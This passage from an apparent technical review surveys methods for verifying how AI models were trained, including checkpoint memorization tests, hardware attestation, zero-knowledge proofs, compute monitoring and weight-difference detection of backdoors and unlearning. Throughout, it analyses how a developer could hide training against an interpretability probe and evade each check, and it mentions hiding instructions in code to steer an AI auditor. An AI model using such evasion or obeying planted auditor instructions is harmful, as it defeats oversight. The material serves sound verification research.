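Suppose a forger replaces one example in step 5,000. This changes the example's hash, and with it the seed, the initial weights and the order of all the data. The forger chose the substitute to fit the weights at step 5,000, but the new record describes a run that would never have reached those weights. Choi and colleagues argue that this rules out forgeries like those of Kong and colleagues.

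"Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" uses the term "proof-of-training-data" for a scheme that establishes which data produced a model. The paper describes its tests as heuristics and doesn't claim a provably secure scheme.

The seed helps only if the verifier can tell whether the developer followed the resulting order, which requires a trace of that order in the checkpoints.

### Claimed data that the developer didn't use

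A model usually does better on text it has just been trained on than on similar text it has never been trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this memorization as

M(d, W) = average validation loss − loss on d

A passage's memorization at a checkpoint is the average validation loss minus the loss on that passage. Suppose the average validation loss falls from 3.10 to 3.00 between two checkpoints, and the loss on one passage falls from 3.15 to 2.80. The passage's memorization rises from −0.05 to 0.20, a jump of 0.25. If the developer trained on the passage between these checkpoints, it should usually show a larger jump over that interval than passages used in other parts of the run.

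To test the order, the verifier finds the median jump among random examples from the entire training set, then counts how many of the examples logged for this stretch have a larger jump. If the logged order is unrelated to the checkpoint, about half will. The probability that 65 or more out of 100 would do so by chance is about 0.2%. The verifier can also combine the counts from many checkpoints.

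The main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text from the OpenWebText dataset over 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000. Choi and colleagues also tested models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters from Pythia, an open model family with a published data order. On average, memorization of each stretch of data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after it. The effect was clearer in larger models, and a 1% sample of the data was often enough to see it. With a sample of that size, the new tests add 1.3% to the computation used for the original training.

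The researchers then simulated false records. In one, they joined two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint, as a developer might do to hide the data from the early part of the second run. The weights jumped at the join, as expected, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data logged before it. A developer could hide the jump by inserting checkpoints that blend the weights on either side. These blended checkpoints gave a smooth validation loss but failed the memorization test because they were not produced by training on the logged data.

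A developer might also log a batch that it never used. To look for this, the verifier finds the cutoff below which the lowest 10% of validation examples fall, ranked by their jump in memorization. Few examples that the developer really trained on should be below this cutoff, but about 10% of skipped examples should be. Dividing the share of logged examples below the cutoff by the share of validation examples below it gives

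λ = share of logged examples below / share of validation examples below

λ is an estimated upper limit on the fraction of the logged data that the developer skipped. If 0.2% of the examples in an honest stretch are below the cutoff, λ is 0.02. If the developer had skipped half of the examples, the share would be half of 0.2% plus half of 10%, or 5.1%, and λ would be 0.51.

Choi and colleagues skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in a stretch of the GPT-2 run and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. λ consistently distinguished these stretches from honest ones, even with 5% missing. For honest training, λ was close to zero in GPT-2 and the two larger Pythia models, but too high to be useful in the 70-million-parameter model. A high λ doesn't prove that data are missing, so a verifier who finds one should re-run the stretch.

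### Used data that the developer didn't claim

The verifier can't measure memorization of examples that it doesn't have. To test what it could still detect, Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one stretch of the GPT-2 run, either 50% more web text or 5% more data consisting of GitHub code. The memorization test on the logged data showed no difference. However, the weights moved unusually far during that stretch, and a re-run ended further from the saved checkpoint than hardware noise could explain. For the smallest Pythia model, a re-run also revealed an addition of about 3%.

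Re-running is therefore the main defence against undeclared data, and the distance between checkpoints can help the verifier choose which stretches of training to re-run. But a developer can disguise this distance by adding the same amount of secret data to every stretch, so that none stands out, or by skipping some declared data to make room for the additions. Choi and colleagues counter the first method by re-running some randomly chosen stretches, and the second with the test for skipped data. They also warn that a developer might temporarily use a lower learning rate than it reports, which would reduce a suspiciously large distance.

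They acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of data added in a few stretches, as well as small direct edits to the weights, which could insert a hidden behaviour. Memorization weakens towards the end of training as the learning rate falls, though it was still clear in the 1-billion-parameter model. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist in advance.

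### The training order as a key

The tests so far need intermediate checkpoints, but the final model also retains faint traces of the order of its training data. Later training weakens a model's memorization of earlier examples without removing it completely, much as old text often remains faintly visible on a palimpsest, a parchment that has been erased and written on again. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use these traces to test whether one model derives from another.

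The tester computes the probability the model assigns to each of many training examples, ranks the examples by probability, and calculates the rank correlation with their positions in the training order. Suppose the probabilities of five examples, listed in training order, rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 from lowest to highest. The correlation is 0.8. The p-value is the chance of a correlation at least that high if the model were unrelated to the training order. Of the 120 possible orders of five examples, 8 would give a correlation that high, so the p-value is 8/120, or about 0.07.

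This calculation is exact if the developer shuffled the data randomly. For a model unrelated to this training run, the true order is then no more likely to match well than any other random order, whatever the data are and however the model works. Only a model that depends on this training run should match the true order better than chance allows.

In real models, the correlation is usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, but the tester can use many examples. A correlation of 0.01 has a p-value of about 0.16 over 10,000 examples and below 10⁻²³ over a million. Some texts are easier for any model to predict, so subtracting an independent model's log-probabilities for the same examples reduces the number needed by about a factor of ten.

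Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, another open family. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. The traces can also survive extensive further training. One OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data, and the order of that first pass still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰.

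They also found an error in a public training record. According to its documentation, the model pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a deduplicated version of its dataset. But its probabilities matched the data order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰. A verifier could similarly discover that a record describes the wrong run, even if all its entries are consistent with each other.

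This test works with probabilities estimated from the model's text output, so a verifier could run it without the weights. The test also doesn't need the whole dataset. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles.

The developer must not be able to choose the order after training. Otherwise it could sort the examples by the probabilities the finished model gives them and get a perfect correlation. The seed scheme of Choi and colleagues makes this much harder, but the seed, s_rand, still allows about 4.3 billion orders. A developer who tried all of them could expect to find one with a p-value of around 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ by chance. A p-value of 10⁻⁸ would then be very weak evidence, although 10⁻⁶⁰ would still be convincing. It is safer for the developer to commit to the seed before training starts.

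### A hidden stage of training against a probe

Suppose a developer honestly carries out all 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 schedule, then adds 50 undeclared steps in which the loss includes a probe penalty. These extra steps reuse prompts from the declared dataset, so the model never trains on an undeclared example.

If the record ends at step 18,000 and the developer releases the weights from after the hidden stage, the hash of the released weights won't match that of the last recorded checkpoint. A verifier who has the deployed weights can check this with almost no compute.

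A more careful developer would save the last checkpoint after the hidden stage and label it "step 18,000". Neither Choi and colleagues nor Kuditipudi and colleagues tested this case, so the answers in the table are inferred from how their tests work and from their results in other cases.

| Test | Would it notice the hidden stage? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seed and initial weights | No | The dataset hasn't changed, so neither has its hash |
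| Data order | Probably not | The developer also trained on the declared batches in the declared order |
| Skipped data | Only if the hidden steps replaced declared ones | Otherwise no declared data are missing |
| Memorization of the reused prompts | Possibly, if the hidden loss also rewarded predicting them | They would show a jump at a checkpoint where the log doesn't place them |
| Palimpsestic test | No | Most fine-tuned models still match the order of the original run |
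| Distance between checkpoints | Only if the stage moved the weights far | A small movement disappears in the ordinary one |
| Re-running the last stretch | Yes, if the shift is larger than the noise | The declared steps don't lead to the saved checkpoint |

The reused prompts would be hard to find even if they showed an extra jump. Fifty steps use 1/360 as much data as the whole run, so only about one in 360 randomly chosen prompts would be affected. An average over the sample would hardly change, so the verifier would have to look for individual outliers. If the hidden loss contained only the probe penalty, there might be no jump, because the model would not have been learning to predict the prompts.

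A re-run is much more sensitive to a hidden training stage than the distance between checkpoints is. Suppose ordinary training moves the weights by 10 between two checkpoints, and the hidden stage moves them by 1 in an unrelated direction. By Pythagoras's theorem, the total distance is √(10² + 1²), or 10.05, which is only 0.5% more than usual. But a re-run of the declared steps would end 1 away from the saved checkpoint, an obvious discrepancy if hardware noise accounts for only 0.1.

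The verifier still has to re-run the stretch that contains the hidden stage, and if it picks 3 of the 18 at random, it has a one in six chance of doing so. It should also always re-run the last stretch. Later training could undo some of the probe's effect, so the developer has a reason to put the hidden stage near the end.

Without a fixed seed, the developer could try to explain the discrepancy with forged data. It would need ordinary examples whose combined update imitates the effect of both the declared batches and the probe penalty. The forgeries described above only had to imitate updates from ordinary batches. Kong and colleagues had trouble with outliers, which suggests that imitating a probe penalty would be harder, but that is also an inference.

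If the hidden stage used reinforcement learning, the prompts could still come from the declared dataset, but the model's answers would be new. The memorization tests couldn't detect those answers, because the verifier wouldn't have them. Re-running the last stretch of training would reveal a large enough shift in the weights, since the declared steps wouldn't account for it.

A verifier who can't re-run enough stretches could instead look for the computing time the hidden stage used, but 50 steps would add only about 0.3% to this run.

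## Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs

Re-running checks only the parts of training that the verifier repeats, and it requires access to the weights and data. Two other kinds of evidence can, in principle, avoid these problems. The chips that train the model can sign a statement about the program they ran, or the developer can supply a mathematical proof that it carried out the declared steps.

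### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment, or protected environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. The hardware encrypts its memory, so even the machine's administrator can't read the data inside. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, about the program in that environment. For a training run, it could work like this:

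1. The verifier sends a random number, called a nonce, so that the developer can't pass off an old statement as a new one.
2. The processor loads the training program and computes its measurement, which is a hash of the program and its settings.
3. The program hashes the data and initial weights it receives, trains the model, and hashes the final weights.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and the program's hashes. The signing key is inside the processor, and the developer doesn't hold it.
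5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It then compares the measurement with the hash of a program that it has read and built itself.

The hardware's measurement covers the program's initial code and configuration, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), and NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. The program, not the hardware, produces the hashes of the data and final weights, so they are only as reliable as its code. A program that downloads more code after it starts can do things that the measurement doesn't cover, so a verifier should reject such programs.

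### Training on protected GPUs

For a long time, protected environments existed only on ordinary processors (CPUs), which are too slow to train large models. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a mode called Confidential Computing that extends the protection to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Blackwell, one of the latest generations. The hardware encrypts the link between the CPU and GPU and the links between GPUs in the same server. The verifier receives one signed report from the CPU and another from the GPU.

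When running a finished model, the encryption adds less than 7% overhead with 8 billion parameters and close to zero with 70 billion, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). But a paper on the website of Phala, a confidential-computing company, found losses of 13% to 25% on the newer B300 GPU, which were not caused by the GPU's own calculations. The relative overhead grows as GPUs get faster, because the calculations take less time but the protected data transfers don't, so older figures may be too optimistic. Figures for running a model may also not apply to training, in which GPUs exchange a lot of data with each other.

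Training a large model also takes many servers. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs, which is 2,048 servers at eight GPUs each. A verifier would need reports from all of them, and evidence that they exchanged training data only with each other. In June 2026, Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in protected environments, found hardly any published measurements of the overhead of such environments on more than one GPU. It does mention measuring the overhead of post-training a large open model, Kimi K2-Thinking, so protected training of large models seems possible.

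Some developers use other chips. Google's TPUs did not yet support this kind of protection in October 2025, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

A developer with older GPUs could use the design in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026). A protected CPU keeps the weights and optimizer state and applies every update. It sends the heavy gradient calculations to an unprotected GPU and recomputes a random sample of the results. The paper uses this design for differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any single example, but the design would also help against a hidden probe penalty. To add one, the developer would have to falsify the GPU's results and hope that the CPU didn't recompute the affected ones.

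### When the developer owns the machines

Companies mostly buy confidential computing to protect their data from a cloud provider. When a verifier checks a developer, the party under suspicion often has physical access to the machines.

Current hardware isn't built for that situation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that manufacturers have tended to accept weaker resistance to physical attacks to keep overhead low. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that NVIDIA did not claim its implementation could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. In 2025, researchers published working physical attacks on protected environments. Anyone who obtains a signing key can sign reports about programs that never ran, and the verifier can't tell these from genuine ones.

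An attestation from the developer's own data centre is therefore good evidence that the developer didn't make a mistake, such as running the wrong version of a program. It also helps guard against a dishonest employee who has only remote access, but it is much weaker evidence if the developer is willing to tamper with its own machines.

The developer could instead train in a data centre that someone else owns and guards. Inspections might also help. In 2023, Shavit expected most physical attacks to damage the chip in ways that would be almost impossible to hide from an inspector, but an attack that leaves the chip intact would be harder to find.

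Another option is to use hardware from several manufacturers. *Attestable Audits* (2025) suggests this for safety benchmarks, so that each party can choose which manufacturer's attestation to trust. But a flaw in any one of the systems could expose the secrets of both sides. Using this approach for training would also mean paying for the whole run again, and the two sets of weights would probably differ because different chips round differently.

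### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For one training step, the developer publishes hashes of the old weights, the batch and the new weights. It then proves that it knows data matching these hashes and that the declared update produces the new weights from the old weights and the batch.

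In the toy model, the declared update gives a weight of 1.6, and the update with the hidden penalty gives 1.595. A developer who has published the hash of 1.595 can't prove that the declared update produced that weight. The verifier can detect the mismatch without learning either weight or allowing for hardware noise. The proof relies on mathematics instead of the chip's physical protection, so it doesn't matter who owns the machines.

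The main obstacle is cost, because the developer has to translate the calculation into an enormous number of equations and prove that they all hold. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, review what earlier systems achieved:

- ZKML proved a single output of a model with 81 million parameters in about an hour.
- zkLLM proved one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes.
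- zkDL proved training steps for image networks with tens of millions of parameters.
- VeriLoRA proved one step of fine-tuning for a model with 13 billion parameters in about 250 seconds. It covers LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

At 250 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps of a light form of fine-tuning one after another would take 29 days. For full training, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates the overhead at around 500,000 times the original computation.

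Earlier systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performs. They use a form of whole-number arithmetic in which the order of additions doesn't matter, while a GPU rounds after each addition. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the difference acceptable for checking a model's outputs but not for checking its training, where the aim is to show which operations the hardware carried out.

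### A proposal for frontier training

Their proposal reduces the cost by proving only random samples of the calculation. It has four parts:

1. Before training, the developer writes a precise specification of a training step. It publishes a commitment to the specification, the dataset and the initial weights.
2. The verifier picks random examples from the dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
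3. During training, the GPUs commit to intermediate results in every layer at every step. A separate device, which the verifier owns or can check, hashes the traffic between servers. This makes it hard to invent commitments for a run that never took place.
4. The verifier picks a step and some random entries in its results. The developer repeats that step from saved weights and proves that the entries are correct.

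If at least 1% of the entries in a result are wrong, a sample of 4,605 will miss all of them with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The new proofs also reproduce the GPU's rounding, so they can detect a changed entry even if only its last digit differs.

For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving a full training step would take about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. Checking a single operation would cost about $12. A mix of 10,000 such small checks, 600 medium ones and ten full steps would cost $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. Training itself would become 2% to 10% more expensive, mainly because the GPUs would have to add numbers in a fixed order. The researchers measured that part of the overhead at 1.6% to 8.2% on a 7-billion-parameter model, but most of the other figures are estimates.

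How well this mix of checks would detect a probe penalty depends on where the penalty enters the computation. The probe's gradient is added to the ordinary gradient at the layer the probe reads. Every operation before and after that point can still be correct for its inputs, so a small check would detect the penalty only if it covered that exact point. A full-step check covers it, so one would be enough if the developer applied the penalty in every step. If the developer applied it in only 1% of steps, ten full-step checks would have about a 10% chance of including an affected step. A 95% chance would require 299 checks and cost about $4.2 million. The proposal does not give these figures, which are calculated from its prices.

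The researchers estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, but this forecast is for research that nobody has done yet, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the gradient calculation for a complete language model in a GPU's own number format, which nobody has done even for a model with a million parameters. If that turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

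The proposal also leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Both are important in current frontier training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sketch an extension for reinforcement learning in which the specification would include simple reward rules, such as whether a program passes its tests. A reward model would need its own committed training run. They suggest starting with the simple rules.

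### Someone still has to read the program

Suppose the attested program contains the scoring code from the earlier example, which subtracts a probe penalty from the unit-test score and returns a reward of 0.7. The hardware would sign a valid report, and the developer could also produce a valid zero-knowledge proof. Either would establish that this program produced these weights from these inputs, but to find the probe, someone would still have to read the program and trace the penalty to its source.

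Reading the program may not be enough either. If the program requests the score from another server, the reader sees the request but not the code that computes the score, so that server needs its own attestation. The reader also wouldn't see that a probe had produced the preference labels before training, because the labels are part of the input.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the specification secret and showing the verifier only its hash. A proof could therefore be valid even if the specification included a probe penalty. The developer can still prove some facts about the specification, such as that it has no reinforcement-learning phase. In principle, the developer could also prove that it includes no probe, but a program checking this would need a definition that distinguishes probes from ordinary reward models.

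A developer that won't show its code to outsiders could let a language model read it. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor examines private files inside a protected environment and returns only a very short verdict. A verifier could ask, for example, whether any part of the reward depends on activations. The developer might hide instructions in the code telling the auditor to give the answer the developer wants. The paper acknowledges this risk and notes that such instructions would remain in the signed transcript.

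Attestations and proofs also don't cover training done elsewhere. If a developer trains the attested weights further on another machine, the released model's hash will no longer match the attested one. But if the developer does the hidden training first and starts the attested run from the resulting weights, the hashes will match. To rule this out, the verifier needs the starting model's training record and some assurance that the developer hasn't left out any runs.

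### Accounting for computing time

Training takes computing time, so a verifier can look for omitted runs by checking how the developer's chips were used, but an attestation doesn't show this. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that even protected systems often give outsiders little detail about how the GPUs are being used.

Shavit proposed that each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pause the work at random moments, copy the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory, and store a hash of the copy as a snapshot. The random timing prevents the developer from swapping in harmless weights just before a snapshot. For every snapshot, the developer would have to supply a training record that explains the copied weights. Inspectors would visit a random selection of chips to read the stored hashes and look for tampering. Governments would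 keep a register of who owns each chip.

The method suits large runs, because they use many chips for a long time. Shavit calculated how many inspections would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days if the owner had 100,000 chips. A run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations would require 60 inspections a year. A run the size of GPT-3, about 400 times smaller, would require 24,300. Shavit says the framework doesn't cover small training runs or the fine-tuning of existing models.

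By a rough estimate, a short stage of training against a probe would barely stand out. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 405 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the number used in the original training. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the stage takes about 170 chip-hours, or about ten minutes on 1,000 chips.

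At Shavit's rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days, 170 chip-hours would produce an average of 0.7 snapshots, with about a 50% chance of producing none. If inspectors visited 2% of the chips, they would have about a 1.4% chance of finding a snapshot from the hidden stage.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a newer design that monitors network traffic instead of relying on the chips to report their own activity. It is intended for an agreement between rival countries, where neither side could be expected to trust the other's chips, or a manufacturer that might cooperate with the other's government. Simple devices called network taps are therefore placed on the cables that connect groups of AI servers to the outside, where they hash all the traffic. The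 verifier receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the data.

Later, the verifier picks random hashes, and the developer must supply the matching data inside a sealed room in its own facility. Computers belonging to the different parties repeat the work and compare results before anything leaves the room. Guards, cameras and sensors watch for hidden connections. The sampling formula for grader inputs applies here too, so about 3,000 clean checks are enough to show with 95% confidence that violations affect no more than 0.1% of the recorded work.

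Training is harder to monitor this way than ordinary use of a model, because the servers exchange huge amounts of data with each other. The taps would have to handle that traffic, or the monitored group would have to include the whole training cluster.

Taps can miss work whose results never leave the servers. Cankaya suggests comparing the work the developer reports with what its hardware could have done in the same time, but has so far only sketched this part of the design. The verifier could also fill the servers' memory with random data and then ask for random pieces back. If the servers return every piece, their memory has no room left for a hidden model.

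The short stage would be hard to find here too. In 30 days, a cluster of 16,384 chips provides 11.8 million chip-hours, and the hidden stage uses 0.0014% of them. An account accurate to within 1% could omit almost 700 such stages. Even if the stage appeared in the committed records, a verifier who sampled chip time at random would need about 210,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding it.

The developer might instead use chips that are not monitored. At $2 per chip-hour, the price that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, 170 chip-hours cost about $340. The verifier can therefore detect a large omitted run by accounting for computing time, but not a short fine-tuning stage. To detect a short stage, the verifier must match the deployed weights to a recorded checkpoint and re-run the training that led to it.

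### Inspecting weights without receiving them

Protected environments can also help with weight inspection. Developers rarely give outsiders their weights, and auditors may not want developers to see their tests. In a protected environment, the developer supplies the weights and the auditor supplies the inspection program. Both check the attestation before handing anything over, and only the agreed results leave the environment.

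Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that outside evaluators need secure access to model internals, because testing a model from the outside can miss hidden risks. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an interface that gives evaluators internal readings but not the weights, and controls what can leave the environment. An auditor could, for instance, fit a new probe inside the environment and export only its accuracy.

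The think tank Pour Demain tested this kind of inspection on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight H200 GPUs. It used vllm-lens, a program from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies out activations while a model runs. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports an overhead of 33% to 38%. The lower figure, 33.4%, is for GLM-5.1, and the higher, 38.3%, appears to be for another model. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which has an interest in the result because Pour Demain used its platform.

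These percentages compare the same inspection with and without protection. Normally, the CPU sends the GPU a whole recorded sequence of instructions at once. vllm-lens has to turn this off to copy out activations, so the CPU sends instructions one at a time and every exchange crosses the encrypted link. This causes most of the overhead. Without the tool, protection slowed GLM-5.1 by only 6.7%.

The tool is slow even without protection. For what appears to be the other model, it raised the measured time from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds, and protection raised it further to 2.168 seconds. Such a slowdown would be a serious problem for a service with millions of users, but much less so for an audit. At an overhead of 33%, an inspection that normally takes three hours would take four.

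Developers have started to allow outside tests in protected environments, but not yet tests this deep. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a pilot in which neither side could see the other's confidential material. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing organization AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. They examined the model's answers but not its activations.

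The physical weakness of protected environments is a problem here too, and who it puts at risk depends on where the inspection takes place. If the inspection runs on the developer's machines, the auditor could receive a forged report about a different set of weights, and if it runs on the auditor's machines, the developer's weights could be stolen. Using a data centre that neither controls would reduce both risks.

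## What training leaves behind in a model

A verifier with access to a model's weights can ask whether the model has changed since an earlier version, what it learned from the change, and which loss or reward the developer used. Researchers have mostly studied the first two questions, but a claim about interpretability signals concerns the third.

### Subtracting a reference model

The most successful methods compare the model with a reference model, such as an earlier checkpoint. Both models process the same text, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes most of what they share.

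Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, applied this to models that someone had fine-tuned, or trained further, on data about a single subject. The examiner had both models but not the fine-tuning data:

1. It runs both models on 10,000 random web texts and records a middle layer's activations at the first five tokens.
2. It subtracts the reference model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averages the differences over all the texts.
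3. It turns the average into words. One way is to add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers everyday questions, which pushes the answers towards the subject of the fine-tuning data.
4. A language model reads the results, puts a few questions to both models, and guesses what the fine-tuning data taught.

Suppose a layer has two activations, and the differences for three texts are (0.5, 0.1), (0.4, −0.1) and (0.6, 0). They average (0.5, 0). The changes in the second activation depend on the text and cancel out, while the first activation shifts in the same direction for every text.

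The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The examiner named the broad subject for 91% of them with five questions. A language model that could only chat with the two models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The examiner got most of the details right for only 30% of the models. One model was trained only on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats, and the examiner identified cats as the subject without asking any questions.

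Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning text is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along the average difference between the two models, and replaced it with the reference model's. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested, and the loss on ordinary text fell in two of them.

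A constant shift is less useful when the training data also contain ordinary text, because it raises the loss on that text. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 web texts, the examiner's average grades no longer exceeded the grade for naming the broad subject. Some models also learned the intended facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace, so a probe penalty applied during such training might not leave one either.

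### Differences between the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the weights themselves. For one layer, the difference is

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_reference

For an activation a, ΔW · a is the change fine-tuning made to the layer's output. The top singular vectors of ΔW give the directions in which the output changes most. Suppose ΔW has the rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0). An activation of (1, 0) then shifts the output by (0.6, 0.8), and an activation of (0, 1) doesn't shift it. The only direction to monitor is (0.6, 0.8), because fine-tuning changes the output only along that direction.

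In a real model, Zhong and Raghunathan monitor 40 directions per layer. They run ordinary conversations through the model, record the range of its activations along each direction, and flag any later input that falls outside one of these ranges. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has about a 2/n chance of falling outside the range for a given direction, so with t directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For a model with 32 layers, t is 1,280, so after a million inputs the rate is at most about 0.26%.

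A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase, called a trigger, switches on. In tests on models with backdoors, the method flagged 56% to 100% of answers to prompts containing the trigger, with false alarms on about 1% of ordinary inputs. On models that had been through unlearning, it flagged 36% to 95% of answers about the removed topics. But an examiner who doesn't know the trigger would discover the backdoor only if the trigger happened to appear in the test conversations.

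The method can also show what an ordinary model learned. When Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the open model OLMo, the unusual ones included many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They traced these requests to a dataset in OLMo's public training data.

A developer could evade the method by shuffling the order of the model's internal dimensions. The model would work as before, but the subtraction would compare unrelated weights. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the examiner could notice this because the difference would be unusually large.

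### Signs of unlearning

Unlearning here means further training to remove knowledge from a model. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2025) studied two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, on four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. RMU adds a loss that pushes the model's activations for dangerous questions towards a random vector. NPO trains the model away from its previous responses on the data to be forgotten.

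RMU closely resembles training against a probe, because the gradient of its loss passes through the model's activations, so the traces it leaves are encouraging for a verifier. Chen and colleagues collected answers from the original and unlearned versions of each model, trained a classifier to tell them apart, and tested it on new questions, where guessing would be right half the time.

| What the classifier reads | RMU, removed topics | RMU, other topics | NPO, all topics |
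|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 91–95% | 50–96% | 99–100% |
| Final-layer activations | 99–100% | 98–100% | 99–100% |

NPO was easy to detect partly because it damaged the model so much. The largest model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 72% to 42%, and its answers were often gibberish. RMU lowered the score by less than two percentage points, so detecting it from activations with high accuracy is more impressive.

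However, each classifier learned from labelled answers by the two models it later had to tell apart. A verifier who doesn't know whether a model has been through unlearning has no such labels. The researchers also trained a single classifier to recognize all four original models and their RMU versions from text. On general knowledge questions, it attributed 48% of the original Zephyr-7B's answers to the unlearned version and only 25% to the original, a false alarm rate too high to support an accusation.

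### Estimating the mix of training data

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a model's fine-tuning data came from each of several known domains. The examiner needs the weights before and after fine-tuning and some examples from every domain.

1. It blends the two sets of weights in 15 different proportions, as a substitute for the missing checkpoints.
2. For each blend and example, it calculates how a training step on that example would move the weights, and how much of this movement points towards the fine-tuned model.
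3. It averages these scores within each domain.
4. A small neural network converts the averages into estimated shares.

Suppose fine-tuning moved a model's weights in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A sports article that would move the weights by (2, 1) scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. A business article that would move them by (−1, 1) scores 0.2. If other sports and business articles score similarly, the model probably trained on more sports than business.

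The small network first has to learn from models with known data mixes, so Huang and colleagues fine-tuned 40 models for each dataset and model type. In each round of testing, the network learned from 32 of them and estimated the mixes of the other eight. The estimated shares were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal shares.

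BERT and GPT-2 Small are old and tiny by current standards, and the domains were categories such as news topics. Huang and colleagues leave large language models, which are trained in several stages, to future work. WARP also requires the examiner to choose a loss before calculating the training steps, so the examiner has to assume which objective the developer used.

### When there is no reference model

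Without a reference model, the examiner can't separate the effects of recent training from everything else the model has learned. When given a reference model, Zhong and Raghunathan's method flagged at least 98% of the prompts with triggers in each of five backdoored models. When they applied it to the fine-tuned weights alone, it flagged all of these prompts in two models, 41% in another, and 6% to 7% in the remaining two. The false alarm rate was about 10%, so in those last two models the method was less likely to flag a prompt with the trigger than an ordinary one.

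Giving the weights to a language model doesn't seem to work either. In *Mixed Signals* (2026), language models examined networks for analysing brain and heart recordings and tried to identify what each had been trained to do. The best score was 0.33, hardly better than the 0.29 on control networks never trained on any task.

For a frontier model, the natural reference is an earlier checkpoint, which usually only the developer has. The verifier also has to know what happened before that checkpoint. If the developer had already trained against a probe, both models would show the effects, and subtracting one from the other could remove the evidence.

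The reference can be older than the version immediately before the training in question. Minder and colleagues also compared some of their fine-tuned chat models with the base models from before chat training. The examiner did about as well with these older references, although the difference now included all of the chat training. An older reference may therefore be good enough for narrow fine-tuning, which leaves strong traces, but this is less clear for a weak penalty spread over a long run.

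### The same behaviour from different training

Researchers usually test inspection methods on models they have deliberately trained to behave oddly. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined how much the results depend on how the models are made. They trained 61 models with about a billion parameters each, based on OLMo and Google's Gemma. Each model learned one of three behaviours: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in conversations about the military.

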